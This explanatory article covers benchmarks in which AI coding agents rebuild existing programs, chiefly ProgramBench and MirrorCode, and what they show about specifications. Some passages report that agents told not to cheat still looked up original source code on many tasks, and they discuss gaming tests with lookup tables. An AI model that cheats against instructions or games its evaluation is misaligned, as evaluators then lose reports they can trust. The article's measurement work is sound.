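# Rebuilding existing software as a test of AI coding ability, and what it shows about writing new software

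## Why evaluators ask AI to rebuild existing programs

In a rebuilding task, an AI system has to write a program that behaves like an existing one, called the *reference program*, without seeing that program's source code. The *specification* defines what the copy must do. It can be a document, a set of tests, or the reference program itself in a form that the AI can run but not read. Since late 2024, several research groups have gathered such tasks into benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with a fixed scoring method, and used the scores to estimate how much software an AI can build on its own.

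These tests evaluate coding agents. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line and a file editor, that works through many steps on its own. Without tools, the model only produces text. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the software developer Simon Willison defines agents as systems that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An ordinary program called the harness runs this loop. According to the workshop notes *Coding agents*, it sends the model a prompt, checks whether the model has requested a tool, runs the tool, returns the result to the model and repeats. For example, the model writes a file, tries to compile it, reads the error message, edits the file and tries again, for hours if necessary.

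*TestSuiteBench* (2026), a study of how well agents write tests, includes the instructions for one task of this kind. The agent must write a codebase from scratch that satisfies a specification in its workspace. It may not search the internet, copy a repository (a project's folder of code) or download the original project. It must also provide a script that builds a single executable file. The evaluators remove everything else before they run their tests, so the program cannot depend on any other file.

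### From single functions to whole programs

Early coding benchmarks used much smaller tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each require one function. The model gets the function's name, its inputs and a short description, and writes the body. An average of 7.7 small tests per problem then check the result. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because they worried that a model might remember an answer instead of working it out. Their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the site where programmers publish code, which already held solutions to many published exercises.

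Most HumanEval problems take only a few lines to solve. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted a test closer to a programmer's daily work. They collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, usually a bug or a feature request. The model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and must produce a patch. Evaluators apply the patch and run the project's own tests. At least one of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and others check whether the patch broke anything. The human fixes changed only 33 lines on average, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit in unfamiliar code.

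The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of the issues in SWE-bench. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists two models at about 96% by November 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI had engineers screen for fairness. OpenAI had already given up on the subset by then. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 audited problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce the human fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

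Other researchers had meanwhile moved to larger tasks. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted only 18 to 22% of SWE-bench's problems as feature requests. In each of its own 200 tasks, the agent must build a complete feature, either within an existing codebase or from scratch.

A programmer adding even a large feature to an existing project inherits most of the big decisions from earlier programmers. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) lists the decisions a programmer starting from nothing has to make before writing any code: which language and build system to use, how to organise the code, which data structures should represent the program's main objects, and how to detect and report errors. An evaluator has to ask for a whole program to see how an agent handles these decisions.

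Whole programs, however, are hard to grade. Suppose an evaluator asks for a new bookkeeping tool for small charities. No test suite for it exists, and two good answers might differ in both screen layout and file format, so a person or another language model has to judge each result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RepoZero* that both kinds of judgment introduce bias and are hard to reproduce.

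### What an existing program supplies

An existing program can supply the correct answers for tests because it already has an output for every input. Software testers call such a source an *oracle*. Zhang and colleagues used open-source projects in this way. A language model wrote small test files that call a project's functions, with a range of inputs for each. The researchers ran every case through the original program 20 times, discarded those that crashed or gave varying output (such as a memory address or the time of day), and recorded the remaining outputs as the correct answers. With this method, no one has to decide what is correct, and adding tests takes little effort.

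The method limits which software evaluators can use. Zhang and colleagues chose only projects that produce the same output on every run. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, consists of programs that users operate by typing commands. Much ordinary software, with its screens, user accounts and network traffic, fits neither description, and good results on compression tools and file converters may be a poor guide to how well AI handles it.

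An agent could also copy the recorded answers. Epoch AI points out that if it could see every test, it could write a table that looks up the expected output for each known input, instead of a working program. Most of these benchmarks therefore rely on *hidden tests*, which count towards the score but which the agent does not see while it works. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in the ProgramBench paper that a finite set of tests always covers less than the program's full behaviour. A perfect score therefore shows only that the rebuilt program matched the original on the behaviour tested.

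The size of the original program gives evaluators a measure of difficulty before any agent has tried the task. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), from ByteDance and several partner institutions, contains 104 Python libraries, which are collections of functions for other programs to call. It grades them by length, with 26 easy libraries of up to 1,500 lines, 46 medium ones of up to 4,000, and 32 hard ones above that. According to *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), ProgramBench grades its tasks in a similar way but also counts the outside packages that a program needs to run. With such a scale, an evaluator can ask, as Epoch AI does, what the largest software project is that AI can complete on its own.

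Line count is still only a rough measure of difficulty. An original program may have thousands of lines for rare features that no test covers, and a short program can contain a hard algorithm. For RepoZero, Zhang and colleagues had three language models vote on the difficulty of each task, using criteria that included its length, the number of functions it calls, and the complexity of its inputs and outputs.

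Scoring by behaviour also leaves the agent free to choose how the program works internally. One flawed SWE-bench task shows the problem with tests that depend on internal details. The issue asked for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to take account of type hints. The human programmer who fixed it happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the project's tests import that function by name. The issue text never mentions the function, so many valid solutions fail with an import error, as OpenAI found. A test that runs the finished program and compares its output cannot reject a valid solution for this reason. In ProgramBench, an agent can use a different language, algorithms and layout from the original and still pass, so Yang and colleagues describe it as a test of design as well as implementation. However, the score gives no credit for good design, so a tangled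 program earns the same mark as a tidy one that prints the same output.

### How much the agent gets to see

The benchmarks differ in how much of this freedom they leave. *Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the least. It takes 54 Python libraries with thorough documentation and tests, empties the body of every public function, and deletes the private helper functions. The agent receives this skeleton and the library's documentation, a PDF of up to 300,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and writes the missing code. The skeleton keeps the original division into files and the names and inputs of the public functions.

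The agent in Commit0 also has the unit tests that determine its score, and can run them any number of times. Zhao and colleagues designed it this way because they wanted to study how agents respond to feedback, and because nobody expects a programmer to get a whole library right in one attempt. But the agent never has to judge for itself when the work is complete, so Lyu and colleagues did not choose Commit0 for their own experiments.

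NL2Repo-Bench gives the agent no code skeleton or tests, only an empty folder and one document averaging about 18,800 tokens. Human annotators wrote each document from the finished library. It describes the project, lists the packages and directory structure it needs, explains every function, and gives some examples. The original project's hidden test suite determines the score. Because those tests call functions by name, the document has to give every name and input exactly, and one omission would make a task impossible. To catch omissions, the annotators checked the document against a program-generated list of all the functions and classes in the original code. They also ran agents on draft tasks, and a senior engineer reviewed the failures to separate the agents' mistakes from gaps in the document. These checks make the test fairer, but they also mean that the agent works from a far more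 complete description than most programmers ever receive.

RepoZero also requires a change of programming language. The agent gets a description of what the original's functions do, plus four examples of inputs and correct outputs, and has to reproduce a Python project in JavaScript (400 tasks) or a C or C++ project in Rust (200 tasks). It may not import outside packages or call the original language from its program, and its output must match the original's character for character. Zhang and colleagues switched languages to make it harder for a model to reproduce code it had seen in training. Each task centres on a single test file with between 1 and 20 function calls, so a pass is evidence only about the part of the project that the file exercises.

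*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a requirements document like one a product manager might write, along with a contract that fixes the external interface. ProgramBench and MirrorCode instead provide the original program in a form the agent can run but not inspect.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What the agent does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Documentation, a code skeleton with empty functions, the tests that score it | The original code inside the functions |
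| NL2Repo-Bench | One detailed written specification | The original code, all the tests |
| RepoZero | A description of the functions, four example tests, an order to use another language | The original code, the remaining tests |
| Zero2Repo | A requirements document and an interface contract | The original code, the project's real name, all the tests |
| ProgramBench | A runnable copy of the original and its documentation | The original code, all the tests |
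| MirrorCode | A runnable copy of the original, its documentation, example tests | The original code, about a third of the tests |

These differences affect how an agent can check its own work. In Commit0, it runs the same tests that determine its score. If it can run the original program, it can compare the two programs' outputs on any input, so both the agent and the evaluator can use the original as an oracle. In NL2Repo-Bench, as Lyu and colleagues observe, it can check its code only against the written specification, which is closer to how most real development works. An agent's score on one of these benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

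In every row of the table, somebody had decided what the program should do before the agent began. Frederick Brooks argued in *No Silver Bullet*, a 1986 essay that software engineers still cite, that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing it, rather than writing the code. *GameReplica* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for copying video games, similarly criticises earlier coding tests for measuring how fully an agent implements an existing specification. A high score on a rebuilding task may therefore show that an AI is very good at meeting a given description without showing whether it could decide what to build.

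## ProgramBench and MirrorCode: rebuilding a program from its behaviour

ProgramBench and MirrorCode provide little of that description in writing, so the agent has to find out most of it by running the original program. Yang and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command. The agent can always run the program to see how it responds to a command, but it has to think of trying that command.

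In May 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that no model had fully rebuilt any of ProgramBench's 200 programs. In June, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models tested on ProgramBench, solved 56% of MirrorCode. Much of the gap seems to come from how the two groups set up their tests. Both also use a strict scoring rule that makes small differences look very large.

### How ProgramBench turns a project into a task

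The tasks come from open-source projects on GitHub. Yang and colleagues wanted projects that produce a standalone program, and looked mainly at compiled languages, in which a tool called a compiler turns source code into a file of machine instructions. That file runs without the source code, so an evaluator can provide the file and withhold the code. *SpecFirst* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, counts 107 projects in Rust, 46 in Go, 45 in C or C++, and one each in Java and Haskell. It lists 28 of the tasks as easy, 143 as medium and 29 as hard. The median project has 8,635 lines of code, the smallest 212 and the largest 2.7 million. The projects range from small command-line tools to some of the most widely used programs in the world, such as FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, the database SQLite, and the interpreter that runs PHP code.

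AI agents built most of the benchmark. For each project, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 first compiled the program and saved the commands that had worked. An agent then wrote the tests. Unlike the agents that would later attempt the task, it could read the source code, the developers' own tests and all the documentation. It ran the program on many inputs and recorded the text on the screen, the files the program created and the exit code (a number that signals success or failure). A coverage tool showed which lines of the source code the tests had reached, and the agent kept adding tests to reach the others.

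Tests that an agent writes in bulk can be too easy to pass. For example, almost any program will pass a test that checks only whether it finishes without an error. Yang and colleagues therefore used an automatic checker to flag weak tests, which the agent had to rewrite. They also ran the tests on a dummy program that does nothing useful. The checker reduced the share of tests that the dummy passed in an average task from 18.5% to 3.7%. The researchers deleted the tests that the dummy still passed, along with any that the original program did not pass reliably. That left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task and a range of 224 to 14,645.

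In a sample of 100 projects, these tests ran 79.7% of the source lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Many developers test only individual functions, so Yang and colleagues also examined twelve projects whose developers had written tests of the whole program. There, the developers' tests ran slightly more of the code, 66% against 62%. Coverage was much lower for some complicated programs, such as FFmpeg (46.7%) and the documentation generator doxygen (13%), so a copy of either could lack a great deal and still pass every test.

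In the last step, the researchers prepared the workspace for the agent being tested. They copied the executable file into a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files, because compiling it there might have left traces of the source code. An agent removed anything from the documentation that described how the program works internally. The file permissions let the tested agent run the program but not read it, so it can't use a decompiler to reconstruct source code from the machine instructions. It also gets any images or unusual data files that it needs to try out the program and could not reasonably make itself. It has up to 1,000 steps and six hours.

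The workspace has no internet connection. To test the effect of removing this restriction, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges then read the records of each run. For three of the models, most judges agreed that the agent had cheated on 20% to 36% of the tasks, nearly always by looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed with each other on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks. The researchers kept internet access blocked because telling the models not to cheat didn't prevent it, and they couldn't detect cheating reliably.

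### The first ProgramBench results

Yang and colleagues tested nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness. They count a task as resolved if the copy passes every hidden test, and as almost resolved if it passes at least 95%. No model resolved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 almost resolved 3% of them (six programs), Claude Opus 4.6 almost resolved 2.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost resolved 1.6%. The other six models did not reach 95% on any task.

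The same programs tended to be easy or hard for all the models. Every model did better on small utilities such as fzf, a search tool, and nnn, a file manager, than on FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter. This suggests that the ranking of tasks by difficulty reflects differences between the programs and not just one model's strengths and weaknesses.

The score of zero lasted less than a week. Kilian Lieret, who co-authored the benchmark, reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had resolved a task at two settings of reasoning effort, writing the copy in C at one and in Python at the other. On 11 May, the leaderboard kept by Yang and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 at its highest setting with 0.5% of tasks resolved (one program) and 13.5% almost resolved (27 programs). Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, had scored zero on both measures with the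 same harness. The first published scores were therefore a poor guide to what the next model could do on the same tasks.

### What the copies looked like inside

Yang and colleagues also examined the agents' code. They compared the originals with the 207 copies of 88 programs that passed at least 75% of the tests.

The copies were much shorter than the originals, with a median of 1,173 lines against 3,068. The median copy had three code files against 15 in the original, and the copies' files were usually all in one folder. For the four models that the researchers examined closely, the copies had 10% to 29% as many functions (named blocks of code) as the originals, and the average function was 8% to 62% longer.

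The copies are shorter partly because some features are missing, since a copy could fail a quarter of the tests and still be included in the comparison. The models also chose Python in 36% of all runs, although none of the originals were Python projects, and a program usually takes fewer lines in Python than in C or Rust. These reasons do less to explain why the agents put so much of the code into so few functions and files. That structure might make the programs harder for a person to change, although some programmers prefer a few long files. ProgramBench did not test whether anyone could extend the copies.

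The run records suggest one reason for this shape. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never edited a file after creating it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked more like a human programmer, editing existing files an average of 18 times per run. The Claude models also consulted the original program throughout their runs, while GPT-5.4 did almost all of its work, including consulting the program, within the first 30 steps. An agent that writes the whole program at once has little chance to discover that its first plan was wrong or to split up a function that has grown too long.

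### How MirrorCode works

Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do without human help. Its 25 target programs include Unix utilities, compression and cryptography tools, interpreters and software for biologists. In each task, an agent rebuilds one program in one of six languages. The public release has 22 of the programs, which makes 132 tasks, and Epoch AI keeps the other three programs private.

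The agent has no internet access, as in ProgramBench, and cannot use outside packages. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, which come from the original project's test suite, real data and cases that a language model helped write. A copy has to print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages, so a single misplaced space fails the test.

Epoch AI hides 34% of these tests on average and gives the agent the rest as examples. The agent can also use a tool any number of times to run its unfinished program against the visible tests and see the results. The examples help the agent check its work and show it which parts of the original program's behaviour the evaluators care about.

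Scoring takes place in a separate environment without the original program, so a copy that secretly calls the original will fail. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat for a high score, and none succeeded against the final version of the set-up. The models had probably seen the source code of many of these programs in training. Epoch AI says this may contribute to their scores but does not appear to explain most of them.

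MirrorCode also allows agents much more time and money than most coding benchmarks do. In the original experiments, attempts had no time limit, and each could use up to 1 billion tokens on all but the largest programs. When a run becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the harness condenses the earlier part so the agent can continue. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that one attempt at a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. According to Epoch AI, many other benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks.

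### The first MirrorCode results

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, where solving a task means passing every test. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, GPT-5.5 followed with 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32%. Copies that failed usually passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

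The results look better if a program counts as solved when any model succeeds once. According to the MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, the models produced at least one perfect copy of 17 of the 25 programs, and a copy that passed over 99% of the tests for four more. The hardest program for the models was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. A mathematics package and a library for authenticating email were also hard.

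Accounts differ on how well the models did with large programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any task in the benchmark's "large" category. The paper, as Clark quotes it, reports that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with about 61,000 lines of code. Both reports can be true if pkl belongs to a smaller category, or if the paper counts a nearly perfect copy as a success. Pkl's line count does not show which category it belongs to, since Clark lists 87,000 lines even for qsv_select, which only selects and reorders the columns of a table.

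Later scores on Epoch AI's leaderboard are not directly comparable with the 56%. The leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs. Agents rebuild each program in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada, and make three attempts at each version. Each attempt is limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days. A model could therefore score lower on the leaderboard than it did in June even if its programming ability had not changed.

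### The gotree case

Epoch AI's main example of success is gotree, a program that biologists use to analyse and edit evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks.

The human figure is an estimate with a very wide range. At 40 hours a week, it comes to between 80 and 680 hours, which would make the agent about 6 to 49 times as fast. Even a sixfold speedup would save a lot of time, but the example cannot support a precise claim about how much human work AI can replace.

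Opus 4.7 did not strictly solve the task. Its best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one unusual case in a rarely used command for changing dates on a tree. Because a copy must pass every test, these count as failures, the same as a program that does not run at all. Epoch AI describes the result as near-perfect, which seems a fairer account of what a biologist would experience.

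A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter objected that most of the target programs are collections of separate, standard functions with little overall structure, so an agent can handle them one small piece at a time. Gotree partly fits this description, since its commands average less than 400 lines each. But they all work on the same kind of tree, so the agent needs a shared way to read, store and write trees. The objection fits pkl less well, because users of a programming or configuration language can combine its features freely, and the copy has to handle combinations that no single function covers.

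Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers the agents' ability to explore the most important part of the result. They worked out how an unfamiliar program behaved from its inputs and outputs alone, a skill programmers use when they work with a poorly documented system. In MirrorCode, however, the agents had hundreds of worked examples to guide their exploration.

### Why Opus 4.7 scored 0% on one and 56% on the other

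Those examples are probably a large part of the explanation. An agent working on ProgramBench has to choose its own inputs when it compares its copy with the original. If it never tries an empty file, it will not learn that its copy crashes on one. In MirrorCode, a visible test may well include an empty file, and the scoring tool will report the failure.

Feedback also affects when an agent stops. In ProgramBench, agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of the runs, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits on time and steps did not hold the models back. This is true of most of the models, although Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 29 of its 200 tasks. More work might still have helped, because the agents had no list of failed tests and may have stopped when they wrongly believed they had finished. GPT-5.4 made an average of just 16 calls to the model per task, at a cost of 33 cents.

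Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per task in ProgramBench, and its gotree run cost about 66 times as much. An agent told which tests it still failed would have had a reason to spend more, so the effects of budget and feedback are hard to separate.

The choice of programs matters too. Yang and colleagues built ProgramBench with an automatic process that could accept almost any project with a working executable, and it includes very large programs such as FFmpeg. MirrorCode has only 25 programs, several of them small enough for every model tested to rebuild reliably. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the median ProgramBench project is shorter than gotree, and no model resolved any of the 28 easy tasks in the first experiments.

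The two benchmarks rank GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differently. Lieret found GPT-5.5 well ahead on every ProgramBench measure when both models ran at their highest effort setting, but Opus 4.7 led by 12 percentage points on MirrorCode. This suggests that MirrorCode is not just an easier version of ProgramBench. One possible reason for the difference is that thinking of good test inputs helps more on ProgramBench, while patiently repairing failures over many hours helps more on MirrorCode.

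### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Both benchmarks give full credit only to a copy that passes every test, which turns small differences in reliability into large differences in score. If a copy has the same chance, *p*, of passing each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all *n* tests is *pⁿ*.

For the median ProgramBench task, *n* is 770. A copy with a 99% chance of passing each test has a 0.99⁷⁷⁰ chance of a perfect score, or about 0.04%. If the chance of passing each test is 99.9%, the chance of a perfect score rises to about 46%. The table gives the same calculation for the smallest and largest sets of tests in ProgramBench.

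| Chance of passing each test | All 224 tests (smallest set) | All 770 tests (median) | All 14,645 tests (largest set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11% | 0.04% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 80% | 46% | 0.00004% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 93% | 23% |

A model that cuts its errors from one in 100 to one in 1,000 can thus go from resolving almost nothing to resolving nearly half of the typical tasks. This looks like a sudden leap to someone who sees only the share of tasks resolved. A copy counts as almost resolved if it passes 95% of the tests, so it may fail up to 38 of 770. One that is right 99% of the time fails about eight, so it would nearly always count as almost resolved and hardly ever as resolved. GPT-5.5 has 27 almost resolved programs and a single resolved one, as one would expect if many of its copies had a few faults each.

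Real failures are correlated. If an agent overlooks a command or formats dates wrongly, its copy fails every test that uses that command or prints a date. Suppose the 770 tests fall into 77 groups of ten, and the tests in each group pass or fail together. A copy with a 99% chance of passing each group would then have a 46% chance of a perfect score, compared with 0.04% if all the tests were independent. The table therefore understates the chance of a perfect score for a program that passes a given share of its tests on average, so it is unsuitable for predicting actual scores.

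Visible tests are also more useful when failures come in groups. If Epoch AI hid 34% of the tests at random, a feature with only one test would have it hidden about a third of the time. The chance that every test is hidden falls to about 4% for a feature with three tests and about one in 50,000 for a feature with ten. An agent in MirrorCode will therefore see at least one test for nearly every feature that has many, and fixing a fault revealed by that test will often make the feature's hidden tests pass too. The remaining mistakes should mostly concern rare cases with few tests, as the one failure in gotree did.

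Yang and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. They also warn that the share of tests passed does not reliably measure how much of a program works, and use it only to compare models. Both points are reasonable. A database that passes 769 of 770 tests but loses data in the last one is not 99.9% as useful as a working database. But the rule counts a lost record and a badly worded error message as equally serious, so the share of tasks resolved does not show how useful the failed copies would have been.

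The rule also means that a single unfair test can prevent a perfect score. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives the example of seqtk, a program for analysing biological sequences. The hidden tests for seqtk include two commands, `hrum` and `kfreq`, that the documentation given to the agent being tested does not mention. The agent that wrote the tests knew about these commands because it could read the source code. An agent that can only run the program would have to guess their names to get a perfect score.

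This conflicts with the ProgramBench paper, in which Yang and colleagues report that they checked all 200 tasks and found no tests of undocumented commands or options. The seqtk example suggests that their audit missed at least one case, though it does not show how common such cases are. GPT-5.5's success proves that at least one task is possible. It would help to know how skilled programmers do on the others under the same conditions, a question that one commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* also raises. Without a human score for comparison, a low score could mean either that the models are weak or that some tasks are unreasonable.

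*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests fixing the benchmark by giving important features more weight than obscure ones, showing the agent some of the tests (as MirrorCode does), or checking whether other software that depends on the program still works with the copy. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* keeps the original format but offers 50 tasks with extra checks for unfair tests, ways to cheat, and duplicate tests, which penalise an agent several times for the same mistake.

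## What a specification settles and what it leaves to the builder

Whether it is fair to test `hrum` and `kfreq`, the two undocumented seqtk commands, depends on whether the specification is the documentation, which omits them, or the program itself, in which both work. In the ProgramBench paper, Yang and colleagues choose the program. Their tests may check any behaviour that a user can observe and that stays the same from run to run. They had tried to separate meaningful behaviour from accidents of the implementation, but concluded after several rounds that the line was too subjective. For example, the eighth decimal place of a result is irrelevant in many programs but matters in one that calculates a satellite's path.

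### A formal definition

An input, *x*, is everything that can affect what a program does, including the typed command, the files it reads, the date, and settings such as the user's language. An output is everything the program does in response, including the text it prints, the files it writes and its exit code. A specification, *S*, gives the set *S*(*x*) of acceptable outputs for each input *x*. A program *p* satisfies the specification if its output *p*(*x*) is in *S*(*x*) for every input.

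In a rebuilding task, the reference program already turns each input into one particular output. It computes a function, *f*, and *S*(*x*) contains only *f*(*x*). The agent has to find a program *p* such that

*p*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*.

The evaluator can check this equation only on the finite sample of inputs in the tests, and many other functions give the same outputs as *f* on that sample.

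A specification that fixes every output still leaves the language and internal design to the builder, because many different programs compute the same function. It also leaves speed and memory use open unless someone sets limits on them. ProgramBench sets no limits beyond what its tests need to run, and Yang and colleagues note that a copy could be orders of magnitude slower than the original and still pass.

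A written specification usually allows several outputs for the same input. If it requires an error message but does not give the wording, *S*(*x*) contains every message that a reasonable reader would accept, so two correct programs can print different messages.

A person who invents a program has to choose the function *f* as well as the program *p* that computes it. Tests can then show whether *p* computes *f*, but not whether *f* was worth computing. That depends on what the program does for its users. No existing program or table contains the answer, so the builder has to ask people, watch them use an early version, or guess.

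### What the calendar program has already decided

The command `cal`, which dates from early Unix, prints a calendar in a text window. MirrorCode includes a calendar utility among its simpler programs. A builder can learn what `cal` should do from three sources: the Open Group's *cal*, which is a page of the official Unix standard; *cal(1)*, the manual for the version that comes with Linux; and the Linux program itself, which anyone can run.

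| Decision | Official standard | Linux manual | Running program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of `cal 83` | The year 83, not 1983 | The same rule | Fixed |
| September 1752 | The 2nd is followed by the 14th | The same, unless the user sets an option | Fixed |
| Layout of the calendar | Explicitly left open | Options for the layout, but no exact spacing | Every space and line break fixed |
| Wording of error messages | Open | Open | Fixed |
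| Language, data structures, files | Open | Open | Open |

Some of these decisions would surprise a new builder. By default, the Linux version changes from the Julian to the Gregorian calendar in September 1752 for all users, which is when the British Empire changed and dropped eleven days. Its manual lists this under known bugs, because other places changed at other times, starting in October 1582. A builder who gave Italian users the 1582 date by default would make the calendar more accurate for them, but the program would match the original less closely.

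There are many smaller decisions of this kind. The Linux version puts 1 January in week 1 if weeks start on a Sunday, but if they start on a Monday, week 1 is the week with the year's first Thursday. Its `--julian` option numbers the days from 1 to 366 and has nothing to do with the Julian calendar. Someone originally had to think through each of these decisions, but an agent with access to the program only has to notice them.

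The documents are sometimes wrong about the program. The Open Group says that earlier versions of its standard required `cal 2000` to print only one month of the year 2000, the one matching the current month. Every known version of `cal` printed the whole year, so the Open Group corrected the standard to match. The Open Group's *The Single UNIX Specification, Version 2* (1997) also described the output simply as a Gregorian calendar. Taken literally, that gives September 1752 all 30 of its days, and a later edition changed the text to allow the traditional gap. An agent given only the 1997 document could therefore follow it faithfully and still fail a test taken from a real `cal`.

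The same month shows how much depends on the choice of tests. The standard covers the years 1 to 9999, or 119,988 months. A copy whose only error was to print 30 days for September 1752 would get one of them wrong. A typical ProgramBench task has 770 tests. If an evaluator tested that many months picked at random, the chance of including that one would be about 0.6%. An evaluator who knows about 1752 will include it on purpose. A computer could also quickly compare all 119,988 months, but it could not do this for every combination of options, languages and window widths.

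### Which decisions come back with a vaguer request

A builder who had never heard of `cal` and received only the request "help me plan my month" would still have to choose the language, data structures and files, and would also have to decide nearly everything that the original program had settled.

The builder first has to decide what a plan is. It could be a list of appointments, a set of tasks with deadlines, or a forecast of what the user can afford. `cal` stores nothing between uses, but a planner probably has to save data, so the builder must also decide where to keep it and who may see it. If the user sets a monthly event starting on 31 January, the program could skip February, move the event to the last day of February, or ask the user. A grid of dates may not help someone whose real problem is agreeing to too many meetings.

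These choices also affect the ones that were already left to the builder. A program that prints a calendar month can calculate everything from the month and year, but one that shares appointments between several people has to store them and handle two people editing the same entry. Two builders could both satisfy the user with programs that have no commands in common. Comparing the programs' outputs would show that they differ, but not which one helps the user more.

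The request does rule out some programs, such as a compression tool, but *S*(*x*) is still enormous. The user may not be able to say where it ends until they see an example outside it.

### Unseen, unbuilt and unspecified programs

When people ask whether an AI can write "new" software, they may mean any of three things.

An *unseen* program exists, but its code was not in the model's training data. For example, a company might have written a program twenty years ago and kept it private ever since. If an evaluator lets an agent run it, as in ProgramBench, the agent cannot remember the code, but it can find the right output for any input by trying it. Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to an unseen codebase. Its three private programs do not necessarily test this, because keeping a program's name out of a benchmark does not ensure that its code is absent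 from the training data. An unseen program might also be quite ordinary. If it compresses files with a textbook method, a model could know the method well without having seen the code.

An *unbuilt* program has a full specification but no implementation yet. Suppose a standards committee published a new file format yesterday. The committee has decided what a correct program must do, so the builder does not have to invent its purpose. But the builder has no existing program to run when a sentence in the standard is unclear, and nobody has yet found the standard's mistakes by trying to build from it. If the first edition of the `cal` standard had come before any `cal` program, the mistake about `cal 2000` might have become the correct behaviour.

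Drafts of this kind often have gaps, and *SpecBench* (Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find them before anyone writes an implementation. It uses first drafts of design proposals for five large open-source projects, including the programming language Rust, in which expert reviewers had already found omissions, ambiguities, contradictions and errors. Agents had to find these problems using the draft, the project's code and its earlier proposals. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 44.4%, with double weight for the problems that a panel of language models rated as most important. The score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, and agents got no credit for real problems that the reviewers had missed. Still, it suggests that an agent that can build from a precise document may not notice the problems in an imprecise one.

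*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) recommends testing a specification by giving it to two independent builders, human or AI, and comparing what their programs do. If the programs differ, either the specification allows both behaviours or one builder made a mistake. If they agree, the specification may still have a gap, because two language models trained on similar code may fill it in the same way. The article's own experiment has a similar weakness. A language model wrote a 926-word specification of a coding agent, the existing agent Claude Code built a program from it, and that program built another coding agent from the same text. Monperrus checked both results by hand and concluded that engineers should treat the specification, rather than the code, as the thing to preserve. But a 926-word specification omits many details, and a model can supply them from what it learned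 in training about how coding agents usually behave.

The benchmark *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) comes close to the case of the new standard. It had agents build 22 programs from official standards and reference documents, including a parser for the C language. The agents had to use MoonBit, a young programming language with few published programs to copy from. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22. The agents could see 10% of the tests, and could submit again after learning that their program had failed the hidden ones. The standards were also long established, with implementations in other languages, so the programs were new only in MoonBit. A model may already have known how other programmers handled the standards' difficult passages.

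A program is *unspecified* when nobody has decided what it should do. For example, a builder asked for a program to help plan a month has only that one-sentence request and, with luck, a person to talk to.

| Kind of program | Code available to learn from in training | Program to run and compare with | Decision about what it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing public program | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator provides it | Yes |
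| Unseen | No | Yes, if the evaluator provides it | Yes |
| Unbuilt | No | No | Yes |
| Unspecified | No | No | No |

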